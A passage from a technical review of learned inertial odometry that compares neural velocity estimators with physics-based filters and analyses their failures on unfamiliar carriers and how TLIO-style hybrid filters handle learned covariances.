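| Shen and Chen | official split, new people | 5.26 m |
| Zhang and colleagues, for FDIO | their own split | 6.13 m |
| *Trust to Teach* | first IMU | 4.78 m |
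| *Trust to Teach* | second IMU | 7.03 m |

The 2.25 m spread is larger than the improvement reported in either FDIO or X-IONet, and it has several causes. Security concerns kept half of the RoNIN recordings private, so later teams have had less training data. The FDIO team split the recordings differently and reported one score instead of separate scores for people who were in the training data and people who weren't. It also aligned each whole estimated path with the true path before measuring the error, which can hide some of the heading error, whereas Yan and colleagues compared RoNIN's paths with the true ones directly.

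Another problem with comparisons to other networks is that the code for some of them is not public. The FDIO team reimplemented four competing networks. One of these, iMOT, had an error of 21.8 m on the OXIOD data, where no other network exceeded 5 m. The reproduction, not the method, may be at fault. A ranking is most trustworthy when one team has run all the networks on the same recordings with working code, and even then it holds only for those recordings.

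The most recent gains come from giving the network a longer history of readings. *SCF-NIO* (Guo, Lin and He, 2026) used five seconds of readings instead of one and expressed them all in the same axes. On 22 headset recordings, its mean error was 1.24 m, compared with 1.61 m for TLIO, the earlier hybrid estimator. The gain came from the harder recordings; on the easier half, the mean error rose from 0.84 m to 0.92 m.

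Their results also show the limits of better velocity estimates. The error in one-second displacements fell by 38%, but the ATE fell by only 23% and the error at the end of the path by 15%. Heading remains unobservable, as Guo and colleagues note, and drifts with the gyroscope however good the network is.

Adding a sensor can also improve accuracy. In *Long-Horizon Causal Inertial Odometry in Multistory Buildings* (2026), a longer history and a barometer together cut RoNIN's three-dimensional error from 5.64 m to 2.83 m on one set of recordings. Much of this improvement was in height, where the error fell from 3.54 m to 0.76 m.

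### What the readings leave undetermined

A window of IMU readings leaves the starting velocity open, and Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DINS-IO*, write it as a separate term, $v_0$, in the velocity after $k$ readings:

$$v_k = v_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \big(R_i(a_i - b_a) + g\big)\,\Delta t$$

If a sequence of velocities satisfies the equation, adding any constant $c$ to every velocity gives another sequence that also satisfies it, but changes the displacement over a window of length $T$ by $cT$. A perfect sensor would not resolve this ambiguity, which comes from the laws of motion.

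A strapdown computer resolves it by remembering the velocity from the previous window, along with all of its accumulated error. A network that sees only one window has to guess. If training minimizes the squared error, the best possible guess is

$$f^*(z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,v \mid z\,]$$

the average velocity, in the training data, of windows whose readings look like $z$. The guess is good when similar readings almost always go with similar velocities. This holds for walking, where gait and speed go together, but it is a fact about walkers and their habits. Liu and colleagues deliberately withheld the starting velocity from TLIO's network so that it would learn only "typical human motion" and leave the physics to the filter.

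Learned estimators can use motion patterns other than gait. *Deep Learning for Inertial Positioning* (2023) points out that the vibration frequency of a wheeled platform also depends on its speed. When Chen and colleagues put the phone on a shopping trolley, IONet had no steps to use, but it was almost as accurate as a tablet that tracked its motion with a camera.

A comparison in *Self-Supervised Inertial Odometry* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that networks gain more accuracy by estimating velocity directly than by removing noise and bias from the sensor readings. On the pedestrian recordings from the TLIO project, AirIMU, which corrects the readings before they are integrated, had an average velocity error of 20.83 m/s. RoNIN, which estimates velocity directly, had an error of 0.16 m/s. Both networks were trained with accurate labels. Integration accumulates any errors left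 in the corrected readings, whereas RoNIN's velocity errors don't accumulate because it makes a new estimate for each window of readings.

### Learning speed from changes in velocity

Qiu and colleagues' main experiment, SSIO, tests what a network learns without true velocities or positions to imitate. They trained it on the output of an "integration teacher", which is the strapdown equations run over a short window. Over a few seconds, these equations give a fairly accurate change in velocity, even though they cannot give the velocity itself.

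The network, or student, looks at the raw readings and predicts the velocity at the start of a window, $\hat v_i$, and at the end, $\hat v_j$. Both use the sensor's own axes at that moment. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \big\lVert \Delta R_{ij}\,\hat v_j - \hat v_i - \Delta v_{ij} \big\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the teacher's change in velocity and $\Delta R_{ij}$ rotates the final velocity into the starting axes. A second term penalizes any predicted speed while the device is at rest, which a simple test on the readings can detect. The longest windows lasted between 0.41 seconds, for a fast four-legged robot, and 5.12 seconds, for pedestrians.

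Qiu and colleagues then refined the student once. They joined the windows of each recording into one large least-squares problem, combined the teacher's velocity changes with the student's own predictions, and trained the student on the solution. Repeating this made the student less accurate, because each round copied its drift into the next set of targets. On one dataset, 80 repetitions raised the velocity error from 0.095 to 0.202 m/s.

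The table compares the refined student with a network of the same design trained on true velocities.

| Platform and dataset | Velocity error with labels (m/s) | Velocity error without labels (m/s) | ATE with labels (m) | ATE without labels (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, TLIO | 0.084 | 0.100 | 2.08 | 3.01 |
| Drone, EuRoC | 0.344 | 0.401 | 3.72 | 10.23 |
| Racing drone, Blackbird | 0.362 | 0.430 | 6.39 | 17.93 |
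| Four-legged robot, MIPO | 0.121 | 0.166 | 0.31 | 1.64 |
| Four-legged robot, GrandTour | 0.070 | 0.095 | 3.38 | 4.34 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.096 | 0.148 | 1.40 | 4.27 |

Training without labels gives similar velocity errors, but on the drones it makes the position errors almost three times as large. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to a constant offset in velocity, which the training objective cannot detect and which causes a position error that grows along the path.

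The student nevertheless estimated changes in velocity more accurately than its teacher over long periods, though the teacher was more accurate over short ones. Over 20 seconds, the teacher's error was 0.89 m/s and the student's was about 0.14 m/s, although the student had trained on windows of at most 3.65 seconds in this experiment. We would expect error to grow slowly for any estimator that estimates velocity directly from recent data, because the error in a change in velocity depends only on the errors in the velocities at the start and end. This does not explain how the student learned velocity from a teacher that estimates only changes in velocity.

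Part of the answer may lie in the training objective. Suppose the student overestimates a walker's forward speed by 0.5 m/s. On a straight stretch, the errors at the two ends of the window cancel, so they don't affect the objective. If the walker turns round within the window, the errors point in opposite directions and leave a mismatch of 1 m/s. Starting from rest also helps, because the change in velocity is then the walking speed. The student could therefore learn from starts, stops and turns which speed goes with which gait, and apply this knowledge on straight stretches. This mechanism is plausible but unproven. Qiu and colleagues say that averaging over many noisy windows explains how the student can surpass its teacher, but that their evidence for a learned motion model is empirical.

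Their main evidence is a transfer test. The equations of integration are the same for a person and a drone, so a student that had learned only to integrate should work on both. Instead, every student tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on had 1.9 to 34 times the velocity error of the student trained on that dataset. Even between the two drone datasets, the error more than doubled in one direction.

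Qiu and colleagues concede that this test does not separate the effect of a different body from differences in sensors, calibration or the mix of motions. The student also reads raw data in the sensor's own axes, so a different mounting angle alone might cause errors. The result is strong evidence that the student learned something specific to its dataset, but weaker evidence that what it learned was how the platform moves. A cleaner test would use the same calibrated IMU, mounted the same way, on several platforms.

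The method described as "without labels" still used some reference data in the main results. The teacher took the direction of gravity from each dataset's reference orientation, and the refinement step took its first velocity and orientation from the reference path. The ATE figures for all the learned methods use the true orientation throughout. When Qiu and colleagues gave the teacher an orientation estimated from the IMU alone, the velocity error rose by 22% for pedestrians and 29% for the MIPO robot. A constant accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s² in the training data raised the error by 39%, while random noise of 0.5 m/s² raised it by at most 9%, because noise, unlike bias, averages out.

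DINS-IO trains on the same physical relation but had less success without labels. On TLIO data, its median error in the direction of a pedestrian's velocity was 14 degrees, but the speed was wrong, and Qiao and colleagues needed some labelled paths to correct it. One likely reason is that their method treats the accelerometer bias as another unknown and has no penalty on speed at rest, whereas the SSIO student had a separate bias estimate and that penalty.

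### Stronger rivals than double integration

If a motion prior accounts for most of the gain, the fair comparison is with a physics-based filter that also has one. Yan and colleagues say a foot-mounted IMU with zero-velocity updates is probably the most successful physics-based system. Wahlström (2020), in *Fifteen Years of Progress at Zero Velocity*, describes its three standard parts: the inertial equations, a detector for when the foot is still, and a filter that applies a zero-velocity measurement at those times.

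If the update resets the velocity to zero every second, the accelerometer bias that otherwise causes an 18 m error in a minute adds only 5 mm per step, or 0.3 m in a minute. The filter can also use the velocity error at each footfall to correct the tilt. This motion prior is simple to state (the foot is still while it is on the ground), and an engineer can work out when it will be wrong, for instance when the foot slips or the wearer rides a lift.

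Zhang and colleagues tested their invariant filter with a one-dollar foot-mounted IMU, tracking a person down the stairs from the third floor to the first and a two-legged robot around a closed loop. The filter recovered the shape of both paths, but they judged its accuracy by comparing the plotted paths and gave no errors in metres. They also report a noticeable deviation from the true path in a motion-capture room.

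None of the pedestrian studies above tested a network against such a filter on the same walk. Chen and colleagues and Yan and colleagues used double integration and step counting as their physics-based baselines, and the FDIO team left physics-based methods out because learned ones usually do much better. The best available comparison is on a robot. For the MIPO recordings, Qiu and colleagues also report results for an invariant filter that uses the robot's joint sensors and extra IMUs on its legs. Its velocity error was 0.199 m/s and its ATE was 0.63 m. The network trained with labels used only the IMU on the body and had errors of 0.121 m/s and 0.31 m. The refined SSIO student had a smaller velocity error than the filter, at 0.166 m/s, but a larger ATE of 1.64 m. The best network's advantage in position over this filter was therefore a factor of two instead of ninety. The comparison also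 favors the networks, because their positions were calculated with the true orientation, while the filter had to estimate its own.

Zero-velocity updates need a sensor that regularly comes to rest, which rules out a phone in a bag and, as *VeloBins* (2026) notes, a drone in continuous flight. A sensor on the foot meets this requirement, but Chen and colleagues consider it too inconvenient for everyday use. Even on the foot, the detector can fail. According to *Robust Data-Driven Zero-Velocity Detection for Foot-Mounted Inertial Navigation* (2019), a threshold set too low misses real stops, one set too high reports stops while the foot is moving, and the right value depends on the wearer's motion. Some designs therefore use a learned classifier to adjust the threshold. Zero-velocity updates are realistic for a firefighter, whose employer can put a sensor in a boot, but not for someone with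 only a phone.

Neither approach solves heading drift. With a residual gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second, a person who walks straight ahead at 1.4 m/s ends up about 44 m to one side of the estimated path after ten minutes, even if every speed estimate is perfect.

Better sensors reduce the need for a motion prior. Over one minute, RoNIN's ResNet had a relative error of 4.37 m for people who weren't in its training data. VectorNav's representative figures for unaided drift over the same time are about 5 m for a tactical-grade IMU and 0.5 m for a navigation-grade one. So a network on a phone roughly matches a tactical-grade IMU that costs thousands of dollars, but its error is still about nine times that of a navigation-grade IMU.

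Over longer periods, a learned estimator can be more accurate than a navigation-grade sensor. The drift formulas give a position error of about 35 m after ten minutes for navigation-grade biases of 0.01 mg and 0.01 degrees per hour acting in the same direction. RoNIN's average error was 5.14 m over walks of four to ten minutes. For a pedestrian, a good motion prior could therefore improve accuracy more than a sensor costing over $100,000, if the sensor's drift is not corrected.

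This does not carry over to the vehicles that use navigation-grade sensors. An airliner in steady cruise gives almost the same accelerometer and gyroscope readings over a wide range of speeds, so a network could learn little about speed from them. After one minute, the two navigation-grade biases produce a velocity error of less than 0.01 m/s. The pedestrian networks' errors of around 0.1 m/s are more than ten times larger, and adding such estimates to the airliner's filter with too small a covariance would make its navigation worse.

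## When and how do learned estimators fail?

A motion prior helps only while the motion resembles the training data. The resemblance can break down when the motion or the carrier (the person, vehicle or robot carrying the sensor) is unfamiliar, when the sensor or its mounting is different, or when the input is corrupted. Several of these often occur at once, so a bad test result alone does not show which one caused it.

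### Stairs, robots and headsets

*Deep IMU Bias Inference for Robust Visual-Inertial Odometry with Factor Graphs* (Buchanan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) tested a TLIO network trained on data from a person walking on flat ground with a handheld sensor. The network's velocity estimates were reasonable on flat ground, but its vertical velocity estimates failed completely on stairs, which were absent from the training data. It could not estimate the position at all on a four-legged robot.

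We would expect the stair failure from a network that outputs an average over similar training windows. On flat ground, a walker's vertical velocity averages zero over each stride, so the training data contained no readings from a steady climb. The robot differed from the walker in more ways, including its legs, gait and vibration, and the test does not separate their effects.

A year earlier, the same group had warned in *Learning Inertial Odometry for Dynamic Legged Robot State Estimation* (Buchanan, Dellaert and colleagues, 2021) that a network trained on pedestrians would not generalize to a person on a bicycle. They recorded 2 hours and 16 minutes of a four-legged robot walking, trained a network on most of the recordings, and added its output to a filter that also used the robot's leg sensors. The network reduced the filter's error by 46% on average, so this kind of network can work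 on a robot if it is trained on data from that robot. On flat ground, however, the manufacturer's estimator, which used no network, was more accurate, with an error of 0.14 m compared with 0.20 m for the filter with the network.

In their 2022 paper, Buchanan, Agrawal and colleagues tried to avoid the failures that a new gait causes in motion networks by training a network to predict the IMU's biases instead. The training data again came from a walking person. When they moved the same sensor to a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, the network improved a camera-aided estimator without retraining. Across people, robots and drones, it reduced the drift rate by an average of 15%, and by much more when the camera failed entirely. Biases come from the sensor, so a change of gait matters less. But the network is specific to one device, and replacing the IMU could cause a similar failure.

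A new mounting can also cause large errors. *MosaicIMU* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on data from vehicles, pedestrians, four-legged robots and drones, then tested it on the TLIO project's headset recordings. The training data included pedestrians but not these head-mounted sensors. The network's ATE was 9.85 m, and further training on headset recordings reduced it to 1.49 m. The recordings may have differed from the training data in other ways. A clearer example of the effect of changing the sensor is the RoNIN network whose error was almost 50% higher with one IMU than with another.

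Many networks take an orientation estimate as input along with the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, so their input can be corrupted even when the sensors work normally. Poor orientation estimates probably contributed to RoNIN's weak results on the OXIOD data. *AirIO* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone network that takes orientation as an explicit input. In a later comparison on recordings of a very small drone, that network had an ATE of 9.5 m, compared with 1.0 m for the network in *VeloBins*. *VeloBins* attributes AirIO's result partly to its sensitivity to orientation errors but includes no experiment that isolates this cause.

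### A racing drone on new tracks

The most thoroughly documented failures are those of IMO, a drone-racing system presented in *Learned Inertial Odometry for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Cioffi, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has no gait from which a network could infer speed, so IMO's network takes the rotors' total thrust as input along with the gyroscope readings. The network predicts the drone's displacement over half a second, and a Kalman filter combines this prediction with the IMU measurements. In the paper's tests on a racing drone, IMO was more accurate than TLIO and several camera-aided estimators.

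A racing drone flies a known track, so training on that track is reasonable. The table shows errors on other tracks, given as the average ATE in metres on Blackbird, a dataset of fast indoor flights. The figures come from *AirIO*, except those for Ex-IMO, a recent extension of IMO.

| Estimator | Five tracks in the training data | Five new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain integration | 27.5 | 20.3 |
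| RoNIN | 2.2 | 13.5 |
| TLIO | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| IMO | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Ex-IMO | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| AirIO | 0.4 | 1.3 |

A network used outside its training data can be less accurate than plain integration, the method it was meant to replace. On the new tracks, every network's error grew by a factor of three to ten, while the error of plain integration, which needs no training data, was somewhat smaller. RoNIN was less accurate than plain integration on three of the five new tracks, and IMO was less accurate on one, with an error of 5.6 m compared with 3.4 m.

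IMO's later results are just as uneven. In *VeloBins*, which compares six networks on four public drone datasets, IMO's average ATE was 1.4 m on racing flights and 1.9 m on the very small drone, but 7.3 m on aggressive flights and 12.4 m on AI-IO, a dataset that includes free-form manual flying. *VeloBins* attributes the last result to overfitting, meaning the network had learned details of its training flights that do not hold elsewhere.

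On AI-IO, IMO's average velocity error was 5.0 m/s, although the drone's average speed was only 1.5 m/s. An estimator that always reported zero velocity would have done better. Part of this error may be due to how IMO was trained for *VeloBins*. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) reports velocity errors of only 1.1 to 1.4 m/s for IMO, also trained on AI-IO data but with a different split. In the same paper, IMO's ATE was still much higher on flight patterns it had never seen (14.6 m) than on flights like those in the training data (4.3 m).

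Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen also identified one cause of the gap. They rotated recordings of a racing drone by 90 degrees about the vertical, as if the same track had been laid out facing east instead of north. The correct velocity rotates with the track and is otherwise unchanged, but the velocity error of IMO's network rose from 0.34 to 5.8 m/s. IMO expresses its inputs and outputs in world axes, and the network had learned which compass headings went with which velocities on its training tracks.

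### Held-out shapes and rotor torques

Ex-IMO, from the same paper, changes IMO in two ways. It expresses inputs and outputs in the drone's own axes, which removes the dependence on compass heading, and it adds the torques that turn the drone. On the five new Blackbird tracks, changing the axes alone reduced the average ATE from 9.0 to 6.6 m, and also adding the torques reduced it to 6.5 m. AirIO, which also uses the drone's own axes, has an ATE of 1.3 m on the same tracks, but Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen did not include it in their comparison.

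They then ran a stricter test on four other datasets. On three, they excluded whole groups of track shapes from training, choosing settings and fitting the rotor model. On the fourth, AI-IO, they never trained on the patterned flights. They trained each network three times from different random starting points and evaluated the test flights once. The table gives the averages.

| Held-out flights | Velocity error, IMO (m/s) | Velocity error, Ex-IMO (m/s) | ATE, IMO (m) | ATE, Ex-IMO (m) |
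|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-IO, patterned flights | 1.08 | 0.46 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| NeuroBEM, circles | 0.78 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| NeuroBEM, figure-eights and time-optimal flights | 1.11 | 0.72 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| NanoBench, crossing shapes | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| NanoBench, round shapes | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| TII-RATM, ellipse | 5.73 | 2.19 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| TII-RATM, figure-eight | 6.55 | 1.84 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
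| TII-RATM, race track | 8.46 | 4.81 | 16.9 | 20.0 |

Ex-IMO had a smaller velocity error on all eight sets but a larger position error on three. Position error depends on how velocity errors add up, and large errors that reverse direction around a closed track can partly cancel. Neither system generalized well on TII-RATM, the racing dataset, where each network had only six training flights.

The torques helped most when they came from the rotor signals. Torques calculated from the gyroscope added nothing new, because the network already receives its readings. On AI-IO, a linear formula using only the rotor-derived torques accounted for 94% of the variance in the drone's forward displacement. When Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen shuffled these torques between windows of the same flight, or delayed them by a second, the improvement disappeared.

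Their tentative explanation is that the rotors have to counteract aerodynamic forces that grow with airspeed, so the torques indicate how fast the drone is moving through the air. If this is correct, the network could fail in wind, where airspeed differs from speed over the ground, by confusing the two. All four datasets were recorded indoors, so the tests could not have revealed this failure.

### Training on more carriers

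The obvious remedy for unfamiliar data is to train on more varied data. Tartan IMU (Shibo Zhao et al., 2025) is trained on data from people, vehicles, robots and aircraft. Its shared network has a separate output stage for each type of carrier, so someone has to specify the carrier. MosaicIMU instead trains four "experts", one for each type of carrier, and a router that mixes them based on the sensor readings.

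MosaicIMU's main test held out a tenth of the trajectories, but they came from the same datasets and types of carrier as the training data. MosaicIMU's average ATE was 4.15 m, compared with 11.94 m for Tartan IMU, which Zou and colleagues retrained on the same data, and 6.95 m for TLIO, which they trained separately for each type of carrier. TLIO beat Tartan IMU on all four types. Tartan IMU was paired with a simpler filter, which may have made its results worse. But MosaicIMU's own variants also suggest that pooling data is not enough. One expert trained on everything had an ATE of 5.53 m and four separately trained experts averaged 5.47 m, so the improvement to 4.15 m came from combining the experts.

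The headset recordings were a harder test, with a familiar carrier but a new mounting. Further training reduced Tartan IMU's ATE on them from 54.27 to 5.97 m and MosaicIMU's from 9.85 to 1.49 m. Zou and colleagues also drove their own four-wheeled vehicle around a campus, using a laser scanner to measure the true velocities. Training on data from that drive reduced MosaicIMU's error from 42.60 to 7.60 m. Its error on a separate drive was 9.73 m. These tests involved a new dataset or vehicle, but not a new type of carrier. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test unseen carriers or different hardware.

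Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion*, came closer to testing a new carrier. They trained a network on hundreds of hours of human motion and 144 hours of simulated motion for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Software produced the simulated motion by calculating how the robot's body would move if it copied a person. They then tested the network on about 40 minutes of recordings from a real G1, none of which were in the training data. The test therefore included real vibration, impacts and sensor errors, but the training data already included examples of the robot's body shape.

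On the real robot, the velocity error was 0.099 m/s, about four times the error on retargeted motion. The absolute trajectory error (ATE) was 3.15 m with the true orientation and 11.50 m with an orientation calculated from the gyroscope. Adding human data to the retargeted robot motion used for training nearly halved the ATE with the true orientation, from 5.90 m to 3.15 m. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Training on a sixty-fourth of the combined sequences gave an ATE of 4.37 m, which was lower than training on all of the robot motion alone.

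Chen, Zhao and colleagues also ran the published version of Tartan IMU, with its output stage for people, on the real G1. Even with the true orientation, its velocity error was 0.391 m/s and its ATE was 18.9 m. This tests transfer from people to a robot more directly, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two networks, because Tartan IMU received only the pelvis IMU readings while the new network also used the robot's joint positions and velocities. Without the joint data, the new network's ATE was 8.11 m.

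Broader training can reduce errors on related carriers, but these experiments give no rule for deciding whether a new carrier is related closely enough, so someone still has to collect reference data from it.

### Plausible wrong speeds

When integration fails, an engineer who knows the sensor's bias can calculate the direction and rate of the drift. An accelerometer bias that causes an 18 m position error after one minute causes a 1.8 km error after ten. By then the velocity error is 6 m/s, and a pedestrian track that shows that speed for long is obviously wrong.

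Suppose a network estimates 1.1 m/s for someone walking at 1.4 m/s. The position error is also 18 m after a minute, but only 180 m after ten minutes. The network is far more accurate than integration over the longer period, but its error is harder to notice because 1.1 m/s is an ordinary walking speed. The error depends on which training examples the readings resemble, so no formula gives its size or direction from the sensor's properties.

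If someone stands still on a moving walkway, a network that uses only the last second of inertial readings would probably estimate their velocity as zero, and nothing in the readings would indicate a problem.

Some network failures are obvious, such as IMO's 5 m/s errors on slow flights, but a check that rejects impossible speeds would miss the subtle ones.

### Finding the cause

When a neural network fails, investigators have no list of physical error sources like the one Woodman used, but they can change the network's inputs or training and measure the effect.

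The rotation test on IMO needed no new flights and changed only the heading, so the rise in error showed that the network depended on heading. The shuffling and delay tests showed that Ex-IMO used the timing of the rotor torques. Such tests can show that a network relies on a particular feature of its input, but not that investigators have found every feature that matters.

*AirIO* compares retrained networks that differ only in how they represent the input. On the new Blackbird tracks, the average ATE was 9.0 m with readings in world axes and 1.5 m with readings in the drone's own axes. Subtracting gravity from the readings in the drone's axes raised the error to 7.0 m. The team's explanation is that the network uses gravity to infer how the drone is tilted.

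MosaicIMU's results partly agree. World axes were again the worst on average, with an ATE of 10.4 m, compared with 8.0 m for the carrier's own axes and 4.15 m for gravity-aligned axes with heading measured from the start of each window. Both studies suggest that absolute heading is a source of error, but their results differ on what should replace it.

Knowing from physics that this change should not matter helped here, and designers can also build the symmetry into a network. But physics provides no comparable rule for how a person's gait should relate to their speed, so confirming that missing training data caused the stair failure would require adding stairs to the training data, retraining the network and testing it on different stairs.

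Investigators usually choose these tests because they already suspect a particular weakness, but an automated search can look for failures that nobody thought to test. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, ran such a search on a simulated drone and found cases that reduced mission success from about 98% to 28–29% while checks on the state estimator detected little. A system with a good average success rate can therefore still fail severely while its monitor detects little. The result does not show how an inertial network would behave, because the corrupted input was satellite data and the learned component steered the drone.

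A search that finds a failure disproves a claim that the system is safe under those conditions, and gives engineers an example to investigate. Finding no failure is weaker evidence, because the search covers only the changes its designers allowed. Nor does such a search show how often failures will occur in use. Panda distinguishes it from accelerated evaluation, which estimates the probability of rare failures and needs a realistic model of operating conditions.

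A search for inputs that make an inertial network fail could easily rotate existing recordings, add a bias or change the apparent mounting angle. Generating realistic readings for a new gait is much harder, since it requires a model of how people move. Engineers turned to neural networks partly because they had no accurate equations for that movement.

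## Which guarantees survive when a network feeds measurements to a filter?

In a hybrid estimator whose network supplies the measurements, the filter's theorems assume that the network's errors behave like ideal sensor noise, although nobody can derive this. The errors must have zero mean, a known covariance, and no correlation with each other or with the errors already in the filter.

Such designs often start from TLIO, the headset tracker by Liu and colleagues. *GNIO* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), for example, replaces TLIO's network but keeps its filter.

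### From one second of readings to a correction

Twenty times a second, TLIO takes the last 200 readings, which cover one second, and rotates them into axes of which one is vertical. A convolutional network turns them into a three-dimensional displacement $\hat d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each axis. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{axes}}\left(\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

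where $e$ is the error in the displacement along an axis. A small $\sigma$ is costly when the error is large, and the logarithm makes a needlessly large $\sigma$ costly too. For a group of similar windows with a root-mean-square error of 5 cm, the loss is lowest at $\sigma$ = 5 cm. Training on this loss from the start did not converge, so Liu and colleagues first trained on the squared error alone.

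A displacement depends on the state at two moments, but a standard Kalman filter stores only the present state. *Stochastic Cloning* (Roumeliotis and Burdick, 2002) solved this problem for robots that measure their movement by comparing laser scans. The filter keeps a copy, or clone, of the state at the start of the interval and tracks how the errors in the old and new states are correlated.

Suppose a walker's position along a corridor has a variance of 10 m², and one second of integration adds 1 m², so the new position has a variance of 11 m². Both positions contain the same initial error, so the distance walked has a variance of 10 + 11 − 2 × 10 = 1 m². Treating the two position errors as independent would give 21 m² instead. If the network then measures the distance with a variance of 1 m², the filter weights the predicted and measured distances equally, and the variance of the new position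 falls from 11 to 10.5 m². The 10 m² from the starting position remains, as it should. Cloning tracks the shared error by keeping copies of earlier states, but according to *Remarks on stochastic cloning and delayed-state filtering* (2025), a generalized Kalman filter gives the same result without the copies.

TLIO stores up to 21 past poses (positions and orientations). For a window that starts at pose $i$ and ends at pose $j$, the correction is

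$$r = \hat d - R_\gamma^{\top}(p_j - p_i), \qquad K = P H^{\top}\big(H P H^{\top} + \hat\Sigma\big)^{-1}$$

$$x \leftarrow x \oplus K r, \qquad P \leftarrow (I - KH)\,P\,(I - KH)^{\top} + K \hat\Sigma K^{\top}$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is a rotation about the vertical by the estimated heading at pose $i$, $\hat\Sigma$ contains the network's variances, and $H$ describes how small errors in the stored poses change the predicted displacement. The symbol $\oplus$ means addition, except for orientations, which the filter corrects by a small rotation. The correction changes the velocity, tilt and sensor biases as well as the position.

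The rotation $R_\gamma$ prevents the network from acting as a false compass. If the network reported "1.4 m north", the filter would treat the output as information about absolute heading, which an IMU cannot observe. TLIO's network instead reports a displacement relative to the headset's heading at the start of the window. Zou and colleagues give a short proof for a similar filter, which applies equally to TLIO. Turning the whole path by any angle $\psi$ leaves the predicted measurement unchanged:

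$$(R_\psi R_\gamma)^{\top} R_\psi\,(p_j - p_i) = R_\gamma^{\top}(p_j - p_i)$$

This equation does not contain the network's weights, so the result holds however badly the network performs. The result rules out the kind of dependence on compass heading that IMO's network learned from its racing tracks.

The proof does not cover the linearized equations, which can still give an extended Kalman filter false heading information. *T-ESKF* (2025) compared several filters in 1,000 simulated runs of camera-aided navigation. Only the conventional error-state filter had an average NEES that stayed away from the value expected of a consistent filter. TLIO linearizes in the conventional way, so it can have the same problem.

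Observability theory also still applies. Absolute position and heading remain undetermined, so a designer can predict which parts of the covariance will keep growing, but the actual errors may exceed that covariance, depending on the network.

### TLIO's results and failures

Liu and colleagues trained and tested TLIO on 60 hours of recordings from a headset rig, whose wearers walked, climbed stairs, tidied a kitchen and played pool. A camera-aided system supplied the reference paths. The test set contained 37 recordings of three to seven minutes each. The baseline added up the network's displacements and took the direction from an orientation filter like the one in a smartphone. Compared with this baseline, TLIO reduced the average heading drift by 27% and the average position drift by about a third.

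The paper's introduction reports a 33% reduction in position drift relative to the "best performing" baseline of this kind. A later comparison of components reports a 31% reduction relative to a baseline whose network was trained only on squared error. Both figures probably refer to the same baseline, because that network was the more accurate of the two when its displacements were simply joined. The paper does not explain why the figures differ.

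The learned covariance accounts for much of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also ran the filter with a fixed covariance that they tuned on the test recordings. Despite this advantage, the fixed version had larger position errors and lost track completely on one recording after a poor start.

They then compared about 60,000 displacement errors with the network's predicted standard deviations. The share of errors beyond three standard deviations was 0.70% on each horizontal axis and 0.47% on the vertical axis. Gaussian errors with a correct $\sigma$ would give 0.27%, so large errors on a single axis were somewhat too common. With all three axes combined, only 0.30% of the samples exceeded a limit that 1% should exceed, which suggests that the network slightly overestimates its uncertainty. Both checks treat each error separately, so neither tests whether successive errors are independent.

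TLIO failed on two recordings of movements that Liu and colleagues say were absent from the training data. The wearer side-stepped repeatedly for three minutes in one and rolled around on a chair in the other.

All the samples beyond the combined limit, about 180 of them or 36 seconds' worth, came from the chair recording. That recording lasted at least three minutes, so most of its errors were still plausible given the network's predicted uncertainty. In the side-stepping recording, no sample exceeded the limit, but the path was still badly wrong. The published figures fit two explanations. The network may have output variances so large that the filter could barely use its measurements to correct drift, or small errors in the same direction may have accumulated.

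### Reused readings and overlapping windows

TLIO's design violates the filter's independence assumption, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the filter integrates the same IMU readings that the network uses to produce the correction. An accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s² adds 5 cm to the filter's integrated displacement over one second. If the bias also added 5 cm to the network's output, the two would agree, and the filter would lower its estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

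To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues trained the network to ignore such faults. They added random biases of up to 0.2 m/s² and 0.05 radians per second to the training readings, and tilted the direction of gravity by up to five degrees, while leaving the target displacements unchanged. In tests with similar disturbances, this training made the network much less sensitive to accelerometer bias and tilt. The lower sensitivity should weaken the correlation between the network's errors and the filter's, although the tests measured only the size of the network's errors.

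Overlap between windows is a separate problem because one unusual stride can affect about 20 successive outputs. At 20 updates a second, each window shares 95% of its readings with the previous one.

As a simplified example, suppose 20 outputs all measure the same displacement, each with an error variance of $s^2$. Averaging them reduces the variance to $s^2/20$ if the errors are independent, but leaves it at $s^2$ if the errors are identical. A filter that assumes independence calculates $s^2/20$ in both cases.

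TLIO multiplies the network's covariance by ten to compensate. Twenty updates with a variance of $10s^2$ each then give $10s^2/20 = s^2/2$. If $s$ is 5 cm, the filter would report a standard deviation of 1.1 cm without the inflation and 3.5 cm with it, while the true value for identical errors is 5 cm. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the true variance of the average is

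$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + 19\rho)}{20}$$

which equals $s^2/2$ only when $\rho$ is about 0.47. The filter is too cautious below that value and overconfident above it. A single factor cannot be right for every kind of movement.

The factor also does not cover errors that persist well beyond one window. Over three minutes, independent errors of 5 cm every second would add up to about 0.7 m, while an identical 5 cm error every second would add up to 9 m. Even if the tenfold inflation were used only to cover persistent errors, it would raise the expected error from 0.7 m to just 2.1 m.

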